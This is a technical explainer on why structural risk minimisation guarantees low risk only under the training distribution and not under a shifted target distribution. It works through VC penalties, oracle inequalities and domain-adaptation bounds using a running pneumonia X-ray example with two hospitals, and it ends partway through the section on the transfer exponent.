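# Why structural risk minimisation bounds source risk but not target risk when there is no target data

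## What are structural risk minimisation, source risk and target risk?

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is a method from statistical learning theory for deciding how complex a prediction model should be. A flexible model can match its training data almost perfectly and still predict badly on new cases. SRM therefore adds a penalty to each model's training error and selects the model with the smallest total. The penalty grows with the complexity of the family the model comes from. SRM has a mathematical guarantee for new cases from the same distribution as the training data, but people often use models on data from a different distribution.

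A classifier trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's chest X-rays can do worse at another hospital. In *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, a model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou reached 97.9% accuracy within that cohort but 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, without retraining. It still recognised 99.4% of the outside pneumonia cases but correctly classified only 59.4% of the healthy ones. Some of that drop may reflect a different kind of patient more than a different hospital, but losses of this sort are common. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compared several models on two outside datasets, and every one did worse there, by an average of 0.12 in AUC (the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one).

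### Risk, training error and model classes

Let $x$ be the classifier's input and $y$ the correct label, $+1$ for pneumonia and $-1$ for no pneumonia. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume an earlier program has reduced each X-ray to a single number between 0 and 1, called an opacity score. A model $h$ is a rule that assigns a predicted label to each $x$. The source distribution $P$ describes how often each score occurs among hospital A's cases and how often each score goes with pneumonia.

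The source risk of $h$ is the probability that it gets a fresh case from $P$ wrong:

$$R_P(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,h(x)\neq y\,].$$

Nobody can compute this number because nobody knows $P$, but Hospital A can compute the training error $\hat R_P(h)$, the share of its $n_P$ labelled cases that $h$ gets wrong. To connect the two, the theory assumes that training cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls this assumption essential and adds that if the distribution shifts at the point of use, this could make the definition of risk itself unstable.

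Some error is unavoidable if identical scores sometimes come with different diagnoses, so theorists compare a model with the best one in a reference class. The excess risk of $h$ under $P$, written $\mathcal E_P(h)$, is $R_P(h)$ minus the lowest source risk of any model in that class.

A model class is a set of candidate rules. For example, $H_i$ could be the set of all rules on the line with at most $i$ decision boundaries, which are points where the predicted label flips. $H_1$ contains the cut-offs, such as "pneumonia above 0.5", and $H_2$ adds the rules that single out one interval. A rule with at most one boundary also has at most two, so each class contains the one before it, and the classes form a nested hierarchy $H_1 \subset H_2 \subset \dots$. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, prove that for one-dimensional inputs $H_i$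 is exactly the class of two-layer neural networks with $i$ threshold units in the hidden layer, so choosing $i$ amounts to choosing the width of the network.

The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, some rule in the class reproduces it. The VC dimension $d_i$ is the size of the largest set that $H_i$ shatters. For decision boundaries the count is easy:

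- Put $i+1$ points on the line. Whatever their labels, the label changes at most $i$ times from left to right, so $i$ boundaries are enough to reproduce it.
- Put $i+2$ points on the line and alternate the labels. There are now $i+1$ changes, and no rule in $H_i$ has that many boundaries.

Hence $d_i = i+1$. In this example complexity rises with the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not always so. Sterkenburg repeats Vapnik's example of the sine functions, a class that has only one adjustable parameter but shatters sets of any size.

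### Overfitting and underfitting

Suppose hospital A fits a rule $\hat h_i$ for each class $H_i$ by choosing the rule in that class with the lowest training error. Moving to a larger class can never raise this error, because the larger class still contains the old rule. Choosing a class by training error alone therefore favours the largest one.

To see what goes wrong there, let $h^*_{P,i}$ be the rule with the lowest source risk within $H_i$, and let $h^*_P$, the source-optimal model, be the rule with the lowest source risk in the whole hierarchy. With the whole hierarchy as the reference class, the excess risk of the fitted rule splits into two parts:

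$$\mathcal E_P(\hat h_i) = \underbrace{R_P(\hat h_i)-R_P(h^*_{P,i})}_{\text{estimation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{R_P(h^*_{P,i})-R_P(h^*_P)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

Approximation error is the extra risk that arises because the class contains no good rule, and a model underfits when this error dominates. Estimation error is the extra risk from picking the wrong rule in the class because the sample was misleading, and it dominates when a model overfits. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error and tends to raise the estimation error.

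*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) measured this trade-off on the decision-boundary classes. The researchers divided the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 equal segments with alternating labels, drew 2,000 points uniformly, and flipped each label with probability 0.2. For each permitted number of boundaries, they found the rule with the lowest training error. Because they knew the true labels and the noise rate, they could also calculate each rule's actual error. The actual error was lowest near, but not exactly at, 100 boundaries, and higher with fewer or more.

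The source-optimal class is the smallest class that contains a source-optimal model, and its index is $i_P^*$. In this experiment $i_P^*$ is 99, since 100 alternating segments have 99 boundaries between them. The index depends on $P$ and not on the sample, so the class that gives the best results from a particular sample can be a neighbouring class or, when there is little data, a much smaller one.

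### The SRM rule

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed SRM in 1974, as both Sterkenburg and *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) record. It built on their theorem of 1971 about uniform convergence, that is, about when training error is close to risk for all the rules in a class at once. In the notation above, SRM selects

$$(\hat\imath,\hat h)\;\in\;\arg\min_{i,\;h\in H_i}\left[\,\hat R_P(h) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{d_i+\log\frac{1}{w_i\,\delta}}{n_P}}\;\right].$$

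The first term in the bracket favours a good fit. The square root is a penalty that rises with the VC dimension $d_i$ and shrinks as the source sample grows. The constant $c$ comes from the theory, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The weights $w_i$ divide $\delta$ among the classes. They must add up to at most 1, and the user must fix them before seeing the data.

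The 100-segment problem illustrates how structural risk minimisation chooses between classes, if we take $c=1$ and ignore the logarithm. The best rule with one boundary errs on about 49% of the noisy labels, and the true rule with 99 boundaries errs on 20%. With 2,000 examples, the penalties are $\sqrt{2/2000}\approx 0.03$ and $\sqrt{100/2000}\approx 0.22$. The totals are then roughly 0.52 and 0.42, so structural risk minimisation picks the larger class. With 200 examples from the same problem, the penalties rise to 0.10 and 0.71. The one-boundary total is now about 0.59, so structural risk minimisation picks the one-boundary class even if the 99-boundary class fits the sample without a mistake.

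In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik describes a procedure that first minimises the training error within each class, then selects the class with the smallest "guaranteed risk", his name for the sum in the bracket. He reported that a five-layer network for reading US postal digits made 5.1% errors when trained only to minimise training error, and that methods based on SRM reduced this to 4.1% and 3.95%. The designer has to supply the hierarchy of classes. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* says that theory offers few guidelines for building a good one, so the designer has to rely on prior knowledge.

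Regularisation and hyperparameter tuning are common practices closely related to SRM. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training error during fitting. Its best-known form, weight decay, penalises large weights in a neural network. Vapnik showed that, for a convex loss, this amounts to moving through a nested hierarchy of networks that permit ever larger weights. Hyperparameter tuning chooses settings such as the width of a network or the strength of a penalty. It serves the same purpose as SRM, but usually compares measured errors on validation data kept out of training instead of using a formula.

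Practitioners mostly prefer measuring error on validation cases to using SRM. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) describes SRM as rarely used in applications, though still a cornerstone of the theory. Kearns and colleagues had to drop a logarithmic factor from Vapnik's penalty to make it competitive in their experiments. For hospital B, the choice between the two methods matters less than it might seem, because validation cases collected at hospital A are also drawn from $P$.

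### Source and target

The target distribution $Q$ describes the cases at hospital B. The target risk $R_Q(h)$ is the probability that $h$ is wrong on a new case from $Q$, and $\mathcal E_Q(h)$ is the corresponding excess risk. Only the source risk of $h$ appears in the theory behind SRM.

$P$ and $Q$ can differ in the distribution of inputs or in the rule for labelling them. In Vapnik's account of learning, a generator produces inputs according to $P(x)$, and a supervisor labels each input according to $P(y\mid x)$. Under covariate shift, only the input distribution changes, so $Q(x)\neq P(x)$ while $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$. Under a change in the labelling rule, $Q(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)$, so the same image can have a different correct label.

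Suppose hospital A counts any score above 0.5 as pneumonia, and its patients' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model trained there with a cut-off of 0.52 misclassifies 2% of cases. Hospital B uses the same definition but sees borderline patients, whose scores are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.55. This change in patients is pure covariate shift, and it raises the model's error rate to 20%. Alternatively, suppose hospital B sees the same mix of patients as hospital A but counts only scores above 0.6 as pneumonia. A model with a cut-off of exactly 0.5 would then make no errors at hospital A but misclassify 10% of cases at hospital B.

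More data from hospital A would help with the borderline patients, because the learned cut-off would settle closer to 0.5. (The transfer exponent $\rho_i$ measures how slowly target excess risk falls as source excess risk falls.) More data from hospital A would not help with the changed definition, because the learned cut-off would still settle at a value that is wrong for hospital B.

A move between institutions usually changes both the inputs and the labelling rule. In *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification*, the AUC of breast tissue classifiers fell by 0.107 or 0.080 at an unseen institution, depending on the training strategy. The new slides came from a different scanner and staining protocol, which changes the inputs. The annotation protocol also differed, which can change the labelling rule. With only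 one outside institution and 22 test patients, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss each change caused. Even the scanner change is not a clean case of covariate shift, because a new scanner may make healthy tissue look the way diseased tissue did on the old one.

### What hospital B can supply

How much anyone can do about a shift depends on what they know about the target before they use the model. There are three cases.

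- Source data only. Hospital A has its $n_P$ labelled cases and hospital B sends nothing, so the number of labelled target cases, $n_Q$, is zero. Any claim about target risk must then rest on an assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related.
- Source data plus unlabelled target inputs. Hospital B sends X-rays without diagnoses. These give information about $Q(x)$, so a change in the inputs can come to light, but a change in the labelling rule can stay hidden. In *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, a model recognised none of the diabetic retinopathy cases in a set of outside images, and a colour correction that needed no labels restored part of its performance.
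- Source data plus some labelled target examples. Hospital B sends $n_Q$ cases with their diagnoses, usually far fewer than $n_P$. Hospital A can now estimate the target risk of a given model directly, with a precision that depends on $n_Q$.

Hanneke and colleagues analyse both the case with labelled target data and the case with none. They remark that when $n_Q=0$, SRM can guarantee low source risk but can't guarantee which model class it will choose. Hospital B therefore has two separate questions to ask about a model from hospital A. The first is whether the model's target risk is low. The second is whether its class is a good one for the target, meaning that the best use of the source data within that class gives a small bound on target risk.

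The answers can differ. If hospital B's true rule is a single cut-off at 0.6, $H_1$ can express it perfectly, but a model from $H_1$ with its cut-off at 0.5 still misdiagnoses one patient in ten. A rule picked from $H_{20}$ can also do well at hospital B because of one lucky sample, even though $H_3$ would have been the safer class to choose from.

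## What does structural risk minimisation guarantee, and where does the proof use the source?

Structural risk minimisation guarantees that, with high probability, the excess source risk of the selected model is at most the minimum, over all classes in the hierarchy, of approximation error plus about twice the penalty. The proof bounds the gap between training error and source risk within one class, extends that bound to all classes, and then compares the selected model with the best model in each class. Every probability in the proof is over samples from the source distribution $P$.

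### Uniform convergence within one class

Suppose somebody fixes a rule $h$ before looking at any data. Its training error is then an average over independent cases, and with 10,000 cases it lies within 0.014 of $R_P(h)$ in at least 95% of samples. SRM, however, searches a whole class for rules with few training errors, and a long search turns up rules that did well on the sample by luck. The proof therefore needs uniform convergence, a bound for every rule in the class at once:

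$$\Pr_{S\sim P^{n_P}}\Big[\,|R_P(h)-\hat R_P(h)|\le \mathrm{pen}_i \ \text{ for every } h\in H_i\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta_i .$$

Here $S\sim P^{n_P}$ means that the training sample $S$ consists of $n_P$ independent draws from $P$, and $\delta_i$ is the failure probability allowed for class $H_i$. Up to constants, a suitable penalty is

$$\mathrm{pen}_i=\sqrt{\frac{d_i\ln(n_P/d_i)+\ln(1/\delta_i)}{n_P}} .$$

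Hanneke and colleagues use the same expression under the root. The penalty in the previous section omits the factor $\ln(n_P/d_i)$ because sharper proofs can absorb it into the constant $c$.

The proof uses the VC dimension to bound the number of ways a class can label a sample. A class usually contains infinitely many rules, but most of them give the same labels as other rules on a finite sample. For example, the rules with at most one decision boundary can label 10,000 points on a line in only 20,000 ways, out of $2^{10{,}000}$ possible labellings. In general, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ points in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways, and the logarithm of this number gives the term $d\ln(n/d)$.

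Counting labellings covers only the sample, but risk concerns cases outside it, so the standard proof uses a hypothetical second sample of $n_P$ cases, also drawn from $P$. If some rule has a source risk well above its training error, it will probably make many more mistakes on the second sample than on the first. Because both samples come from the same distribution, swapping a case in one with its counterpart in the other doesn't change the probability of the data. So for any single labelling, a large gap between the two error counts is as unlikely as a very lopsided result in a long series of fair coin tosses. Multiplying this small probability by the number of labellings gives the bound.

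The proof depends most directly on the source at the swap. The imagined second sample represents future patients. If those patients came from $Q$, swapping a hospital A case with a hospital B case would change the probability of the data, and the comparison with coin tosses would no longer hold.

### All the classes together

SRM may select a rule from any class, so the bounds for all the classes must hold simultaneously. The probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of the $\delta_i$. A common choice is $\delta_i=\delta/(i(i+1))$. Since $\frac{1}{i(i+1)}=\frac1i-\frac1{i+1}$, neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is exactly $\delta$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the source sample, training error and source risk differ by at most $\mathrm{pen}_i$ for every rule in every class $H_i$.

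Covering infinitely many classes in this way loosens the bound only slightly. For class number 1,000, the division by $i(i+1)$ adds about 13.8 to the numerator under the root. The weights $2^{-i}$, which Sterkenburg uses as an example, would add about 693. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) notes that under any such scheme, SRM may have no reasonable bound for a good rule in a class with a small weight.

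The user can't fix this by choosing the classes after seeing the data. Sterkenburg considers someone who finds a rule that fits the sample perfectly and then declares a class containing only that rule. Such a simple class would have a tiny penalty, but the guarantee would not cover it, because the sum of failure probabilities includes only classes chosen before the sample was drawn.

Hospital A already has something useful at this stage. For the selected model $\hat h$ from class $H_{\hat\imath}$,

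$$R_P(\hat h)\;\le\;\hat R_P(\hat h)+\mathrm{pen}_{\hat\imath},$$

and with a fully specified penalty the hospital can compute the right-hand side. Sterkenburg calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" bound. It limits the error rate on future patients from $P$, though it does not reveal whether another model would have done better.

### The selected model against the best of each class

To find out how much better another model could have been, take any class $H_i$ and its model $h^*_{P,i}$ with the lowest source risk. On the samples where all the bounds hold,

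$$
\begin{aligned}
R_P(\hat h) &\le \hat R_P(\hat h)+\mathrm{pen}_{\hat\imath} && \text{(the bound for } \hat h\text{)}\\
&\le \hat R_P(h^*_{P,i})+\mathrm{pen}_i && \text{(SRM minimised this sum)}\\
&\le R_P(h^*_{P,i})+2\,\mathrm{pen}_i && \text{(the bound for } h^*_{P,i}\text{).}
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle line holds on every sample, because SRM selects the rule with the smallest sum of training error and penalty in the whole hierarchy. The sum for $h^*_{P,i}$ therefore can't be smaller, even though hospital A doesn't know which rule this is. The other two lines rely on the event from the previous step, whose probability is over samples from $P$.

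The chain holds for every $i$, so it holds for the class that makes the right-hand side smallest. Subtracting the lowest source risk in the whole hierarchy from both sides gives the result:

$$\mathcal E_P(\hat h)\;\le\;\min_i\Big[\underbrace{R_P(h^*_{P,i})-R_P(h^*_P)}_{\text{approximation error}}+2\,\mathrm{pen}_i\Big]\quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta \text{ over } S\sim P^{n_P}.$$

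Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because only an oracle who knew $P$ could identify the class that attains the minimum. SRM nearly matches that class's bound even though we don't know which class it is. Lugosi and Wegkamp (2004), in *Complexity Regularization via Localized Random Penalties*, prove a more general version in which the penalty can be any quantity that, with high enough probability, exceeds the gap between risk and training error.

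For the source-optimal class $i_P^*$, the approximation error is zero, so the excess source risk is at most $2\,\mathrm{pen}_{i_P^*}$. Sutherland (2023), in *Structural Risk Minimization*, shows that the factor of two is mostly avoidable. The comparison model $h^*_{P,i}$ depends on $P$ and not on the sample, so the last line of the chain requires only the bound for a single fixed rule. With 10,000 cases and $\delta=0.05$, this replaces the second penalty with about 0.012, and the total failure probability is $2\delta$. Sutherland also compares SRM with a procedure that is given the right class in advance. In her version of the bound, having to select the class mainly adds a term $\sqrt{\ln k/n_P}$, where $k$ is the position of the right class in the hierarchy. For $k=1{,}000$ and 10,000 cases, this term is less than 0.03.

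None of these bounds requires knowledge of $P$, so the literature calls them "distribution-free", a term that can mislead readers interested in transfer. The training cases can come from any distribution, including $Q$, but the guarantee covers risk only under the distribution that supplied them. If hospital B ran SRM on 10,000 labelled cases of its own, it would get the same guarantee for $R_Q$. When the cases come from hospital A, the proof does not involve $R_Q$.

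### A worked example

Suppose hospital A has 10,000 labelled cases and considers the classes with at most 4, 19 and 79 decision boundaries, which have VC dimensions 5, 20 and 80. With $\delta=0.05$, the failure probabilities $\delta_i$ are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. The training errors are invented.

| Boundaries allowed | VC dimension | Training error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.265 |
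| 19 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.114 | 0.224 |
| 79 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.198 | 0.278 |

SRM selects the 19-boundary class. Another class with VC dimension 120 would not be selected even if it made no training errors, because its penalty alone, about 0.232, would exceed the selected class's training error plus penalty. Sutherland uses the same observation to stop the search after finitely many classes.

Setting the constants to 1 makes the penalties slightly too small to be proven bounds. The constants in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, by Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, raise the penalties to 0.072, 0.128 and 0.230, and the totals to 0.272, 0.238 and 0.310. The choice of class stays the same, and hospital A can state with 95% confidence that the source risk of its model is at most 0.238. The 95% describes the procedure, which gives a correct bound for at least 95% of the samples that $P$ could produce.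 Sterkenburg warns that justifying any degree of belief about the hospital's one sample takes a further argument.

Suppose two other hospitals, B and C, each want to use one of the three fitted rules. Assume that every opacity score has one correct diagnosis, the same at all three hospitals. The following pattern of mistakes could produce the training errors in the table. The columns for B and C give two possible patient populations.

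| Kind of case | Hospital A's sample | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 4-boundary rule is right | 8% | 30% | 5% |
| Only the 79-boundary rule is right | 3% | 2% | 20% |
| Only the 4-boundary rule is wrong | 17% | 8% | 10% |
| All three rules are right | 72% | 60% | 65% |

Adding up the cases that each rule gets wrong gives these target risks:

| Boundaries allowed | Target risk at B | Target risk at C |
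|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 79 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Of the three rules, the 4-boundary rule is best at hospital B and the 79-boundary rule is best at hospital C. SRM selects the 19-boundary rule, which is the worst at B and has five times the error of the best rule at C. Hospital A's training errors, penalties and totals are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish B from C. The selected rule's risk at B is 0.32, which exceeds the bound of 0.238 but doesn't contradict it, because the bound applies only to $R_P$.

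### Validation and cross-validation on source data

Hospital A could ignore the penalties and measure errors on held-out cases instead. Suppose it sets aside 2,000 of its 10,000 cases, fits one rule per class on the rest, and picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the 2,000. The three rules are fixed after training, so the simple bound for a fixed rule applies to each. With 95% confidence, all three validation errors lie within 0.035 of the corresponding source risks. This margin doesn't depend on the VC dimension, and it is much smaller than the penalties for the two larger classes.

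Bartlett and colleagues show that one theorem covers both this method and SRM. They start with any estimate of each fitted rule's risk that is rarely much too low. The penalty is this estimate minus the training error, plus a small term that depends on the class's index. Minimising training error plus this penalty then gives an oracle inequality like the one above. The estimate can come from the VC dimension or from held-out cases, though the hospital can't train on the cases it holds out.

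Held-out cases from hospital A also come from $P$, so they are no better than the training cases as evidence about $R_Q$. If the three rules' source risks are close to their training errors in the first table, validation will probably select the 79-boundary rule. That rule is the right choice for hospital C, but at hospital B it makes three times as many errors as the 4-boundary rule.

Cross-validation makes better use of the data. It divides the sample into $k$ parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and averages the errors over the $k$ possible choices. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* proves VC bounds for a single validation sample and for $k$-fold cross-validation, assuming independent cases from one distribution. It also gives conditions under which, as the sample grows, the selected class converges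 to the simplest class that contains a lowest-risk rule. When all the cases come from hospital A, that class is $i_P^*$, which is neither of the classes that B and C need unless they are lucky. (Validation across several hospitals gives information of another kind, because it can show how much errors vary between distributions.)

### Loose bounds and tighter ones

The bounds in the example are useful because the classes are small. For a class with VC dimension one million, it takes about 650 million labelled cases to bring the penalty in the formula down to 0.1. With two million cases, the penalty is about 1.09 using the constants of Bartlett and colleagues, so the bound is vacuous, since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that classical bounds of this sort are often vacuous for modern deep networks, largely because the networks have so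 many parameters.

The penalty is loose partly because it has to hold for every distribution, including the worst one, and most real distributions are easier. Lugosi and Wegkamp show that when some class contains a rule with no errors, a better penalty can shrink from the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ to the order of $d/n$, ignoring logarithms. For the class with VC dimension 20 in the example, that would mean roughly 0.013 instead of 0.114, before constants. Loose penalties also push SRM towards classes that are too simple. Sutherland objects that the algorithm's performance then depends on how good its designer is at theoretical analysis.

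Rademacher penalties estimate how well a class can fit random noise on the actual training inputs, rather than assuming the worst case. Bartlett and colleagues describe a closely related test, in which one flips the labels on half of the training cases and fits the class again. If the class still fits well, it is flexible enough to fit almost anything and gets a large penalty. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, argues that the usual VC penalties are conservative upper bounds on such data-driven penalties, so the data-driven ones should do better for a particular distribution. In the hospital example that distribution is $P$. The penalty is tighter because it uses hospital A's own X-rays, which also makes it more specific to the source.

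PAC-Bayes bounds penalise the individual model instead of its class. The user fixes a prior, a distribution over models, before seeing the data, and the penalty grows with the distance between the prior and what training produces. Sutherland derives a simple relative of these bounds from SRM by giving every rule its own class. In this version, the penalty grows with the length of the rule's shortest description in a language fixed beforehand. With 10,000 cases, a rule that can be described in 1,000 bits gets a penalty of about 0.19, before the confidence term, however many parameters the network has. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained further on tasks with automatically checkable answers. It starts from the pre-trained model, so only the change in the parameters needs a short description.

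Methods like these can make a source guarantee informative where the VC bound is vacuous. They can't extend it to $Q$, because they still bound the gap between training error and risk under the training distribution. Even if the penalty were zero, hospital A would know only the exact source risk of each rule. If those risks were 0.20, 0.11 and 0.08 for the three rules in the example, hospital B would still need the first rule and hospital C the last.

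## Why can low source risk go with high target risk?

A model can have low source risk and high target risk because the same source data is compatible with very different targets. Hospitals B and C needed different models even though hospital A's sample was the same in both cases. Hanneke and colleagues generalise this observation to a theorem about every learning procedure, and their proof requires only two kinds of patient.

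### Two targets, one set of data

Suppose every X-ray has an opacity score of either 0.2 or 0.8. For this example only, let $H_1$ contain a single rule $h_1$, "nobody has pneumonia", and let $H_2$ contain every rule with at most one decision boundary, including $h_2$, "pneumonia above 0.5". The rules $h_1$ and $h_2$ disagree only on patients who score 0.8.

At hospital A, $h_2$ is always right. We consider two possible cases for hospital B. In one, $h_2$ is also right, and in the other $h_1$ is right, perhaps because the dense patches on B's X-rays are old scars.

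| | Score 0.2 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Correct diagnosis at A | healthy | pneumonia |
| Share of patients at B | $1-\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Correct diagnosis at B if $h_1$ is right | healthy | healthy |
| Correct diagnosis at B if $h_2$ is right | healthy | pneumonia |

With $n_Q=0$, a learner sees only cases from hospital A, and these look the same whichever version of B is real. The learner's rule must give a diagnosis for a score of 0.8, and that diagnosis is wrong in one of the two versions. In that version, the target risk is at least $\alpha$. A learner that chooses the diagnosis by tossing a coin is wrong half the time in each version. So for every learner there is a version of hospital B in which its target risk is at least $\alpha$ with probability at least 1/2. Without target data, $\alpha$ can be as large as 1, in which case every patient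 at B scores 0.8.

With 1,000 cases from hospital A, $h_1$ has a training error of about 0.5, while the penalty for $H_2$ is about 0.13. SRM therefore selects a rule from $H_2$ that diagnoses both scores correctly, so the rule's source risk is zero. Its target risk is zero if $h_2$ is right at hospital B and $\alpha$ if $h_1$ is right, and a larger sample from A changes neither number. A procedure that preferred $h_1$ would fail at B if $h_2$ is right there, and it would also misdiagnose half of hospital A's patients.

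The theorem also covers learners with a few labelled target cases, as long as $\alpha\le 1/(2n_Q)$. If hospital B sends 10 labelled cases and 5% of its patients score 0.8, there is a 60% chance that none of the 10 has that score, and the learner then gets no new information about these patients. In general, the theorem gives a probability of at least 1/4 that the excess target risk is $\alpha$ or more.

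### The classical bound

Any promise about hospital B has to include some measure of how B differs from A. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every model $h$ in a class $H$ satisfies

$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+\mathrm{disc}_H(P,Q)+\lambda_H .$$

The discrepancy $\mathrm{disc}_H(P,Q)$ concerns the inputs. Take two rules from the class and compare how often they disagree at hospital A with how often they disagree at hospital B. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules:

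$$\mathrm{disc}_H(P,Q)=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_P[h\ne h']-\Pr_Q[h\ne h']\big| .$$

(It is half of what the paper calls the $H\Delta H$-divergence.) The joint error $\lambda_H$, which depends on the diagnoses, is the smallest value of $R_P(g)+R_Q(g)$ that any single model $g$ in the class achieves. It is small only if one model works well at both hospitals.

The proof takes three steps, with $g$ as the model that attains this minimum:

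$$
\begin{aligned}
R_Q(h)&\le R_Q(g)+\Pr_Q[h\neq g]\\
&\le R_Q(g)+\Pr_P[h\neq g]+\mathrm{disc}_H(P,Q)\\
&\le R_Q(g)+R_P(g)+R_P(h)+\mathrm{disc}_H(P,Q).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line holds because if $h$ makes a mistake at hospital B, then either $g$ makes it too or the two models disagree. The middle line replaces disagreement at B with disagreement at A and adds the discrepancy. The bottom line holds because whenever two models disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong.

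SRM controls only $R_P(h)$. The discrepancy and the joint error depend on the class, but not on which model is selected from it or on the size of the source sample. Enlarging the class can't reduce the discrepancy, because it adds pairs of rules that can disagree, and it can't increase the joint error, because it adds candidates for a shared model. SRM's penalty doesn't measure either effect.

The following table applies the bound to earlier examples, using rules with at most one decision boundary and $\alpha=0.3$ for the patients with two possible scores.

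| Example | Source risk | Discrepancy | Joint error | Bound | Actual target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B sees only borderline patients, cut-off 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| B diagnoses pneumonia only above 0.6, cut-off 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two scores, $h_1$ is right at B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Two scores, $h_2$ is right at B | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

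Hospital A can estimate the discrepancy without any diagnoses from B. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart, since the better it does, the further apart the inputs are. Estimating the joint error does require diagnoses from B. The last two rows of the table describe hospitals with identical X-rays, but the joint error is 0.30 in one row and zero in the other, so A cannot tell from the X-rays alone which is correct.

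If the joint error $\lambda_H$ is large, a model with low source risk must have high target risk. By definition, $R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\ge\lambda_H$ for every model in the class, so a model with zero source risk has a target risk of at least $\lambda_H$. Some methods reduce the discrepancy by transforming the inputs until source and target look alike. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this can be insufficient when no model has a low error on both distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the same warning and adds that the two distributions may need different decision rules.

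### Impossibility under covariate shift

In the version of hospital B where $h_1$ is right, a score of 0.8 means pneumonia at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other. The covariate shift assumption excludes such conflicts, but it is too weak to give a guarantee on target risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that this holds even if the discrepancy or the joint error is also small.

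The learner in both theorems has more information than hospital A has had so far. It can have any number of labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, but no target labels. Both theorems assume covariate shift, one with a small discrepancy and the other with a small joint error. In both settings, for every learner there is a way of labelling the target that gives that learner a target risk of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

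The construction for a small discrepancy also works for the hospitals. Suppose hospital A's equipment records only odd thousandths (0.001, 0.003, up to 0.999) and hospital B's records only even ones (0.002, 0.004, up to 1.000). Each of the 500 possible scores is equally common at its hospital. Any interval contains almost the same share of both hospitals' patients, so the discrepancy for rules with at most one boundary is only 0.002. All of A's patients are healthy, and B's patients are either all healthy or all ill. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no score occurs at both hospitals, so none can have conflicting diagnoses. But any rule the learner chooses has target risks that add up to 1 across the two cases, so its risk is at least 1/2 in one of them.

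Target risk can be high even when the joint error is small. Suppose instead that hospital B sees only patients with scores above 0.99. The rule "pneumonia above 0.99" would be wrong for just 1% of hospital A's patients, and "nobody has pneumonia" would be wrong for none of them. So whether B's patients are all ill or all healthy, one of these rules has a joint error of at most 0.01, but the learner can't tell which. Patients like B's are so rare at hospital A that mislabelling all of them adds only 0.01 to the source risk.

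Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the phenomenon does not depend on the hospitals never recording the same score, since one could give every missing input a very small probability without changing the result. They also cite the point that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples. This is realistic for X-rays, since no two images are identical in every pixel. Ben-David and Urner add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the necessary sample sizes can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

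Under the classical bound, low source risk guarantees low target risk if the discrepancy and the joint error are both small, with or without covariate shift. But hospital A has to assume that the joint error is small, because it can't check this without target data.

### The transfer exponent

The classical bound adds the discrepancy to the source risk, so it never falls below the discrepancy, however accurate the model becomes at hospital A. The bound is misleading for the borderline patients in the table, because errors vanish at both hospitals as the learned cut-off approaches 0.5. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) introduced the transfer exponent in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* to measure how quickly these errors disappear.

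Let $h^*_{P,i}$ again be the model with the lowest source risk in class $H_i$. A number $\rho_i>0$ is a transfer exponent for the class if there is a constant $C_i$ such that every $h$ in $H_i$ satisfies

$$R_Q(h)-R_Q(h^*_{P,i})\;\le\;C_i\,\big[R_P(h)-R_P(h^*_{P,i})\big]^{1/\rho_i}.$$

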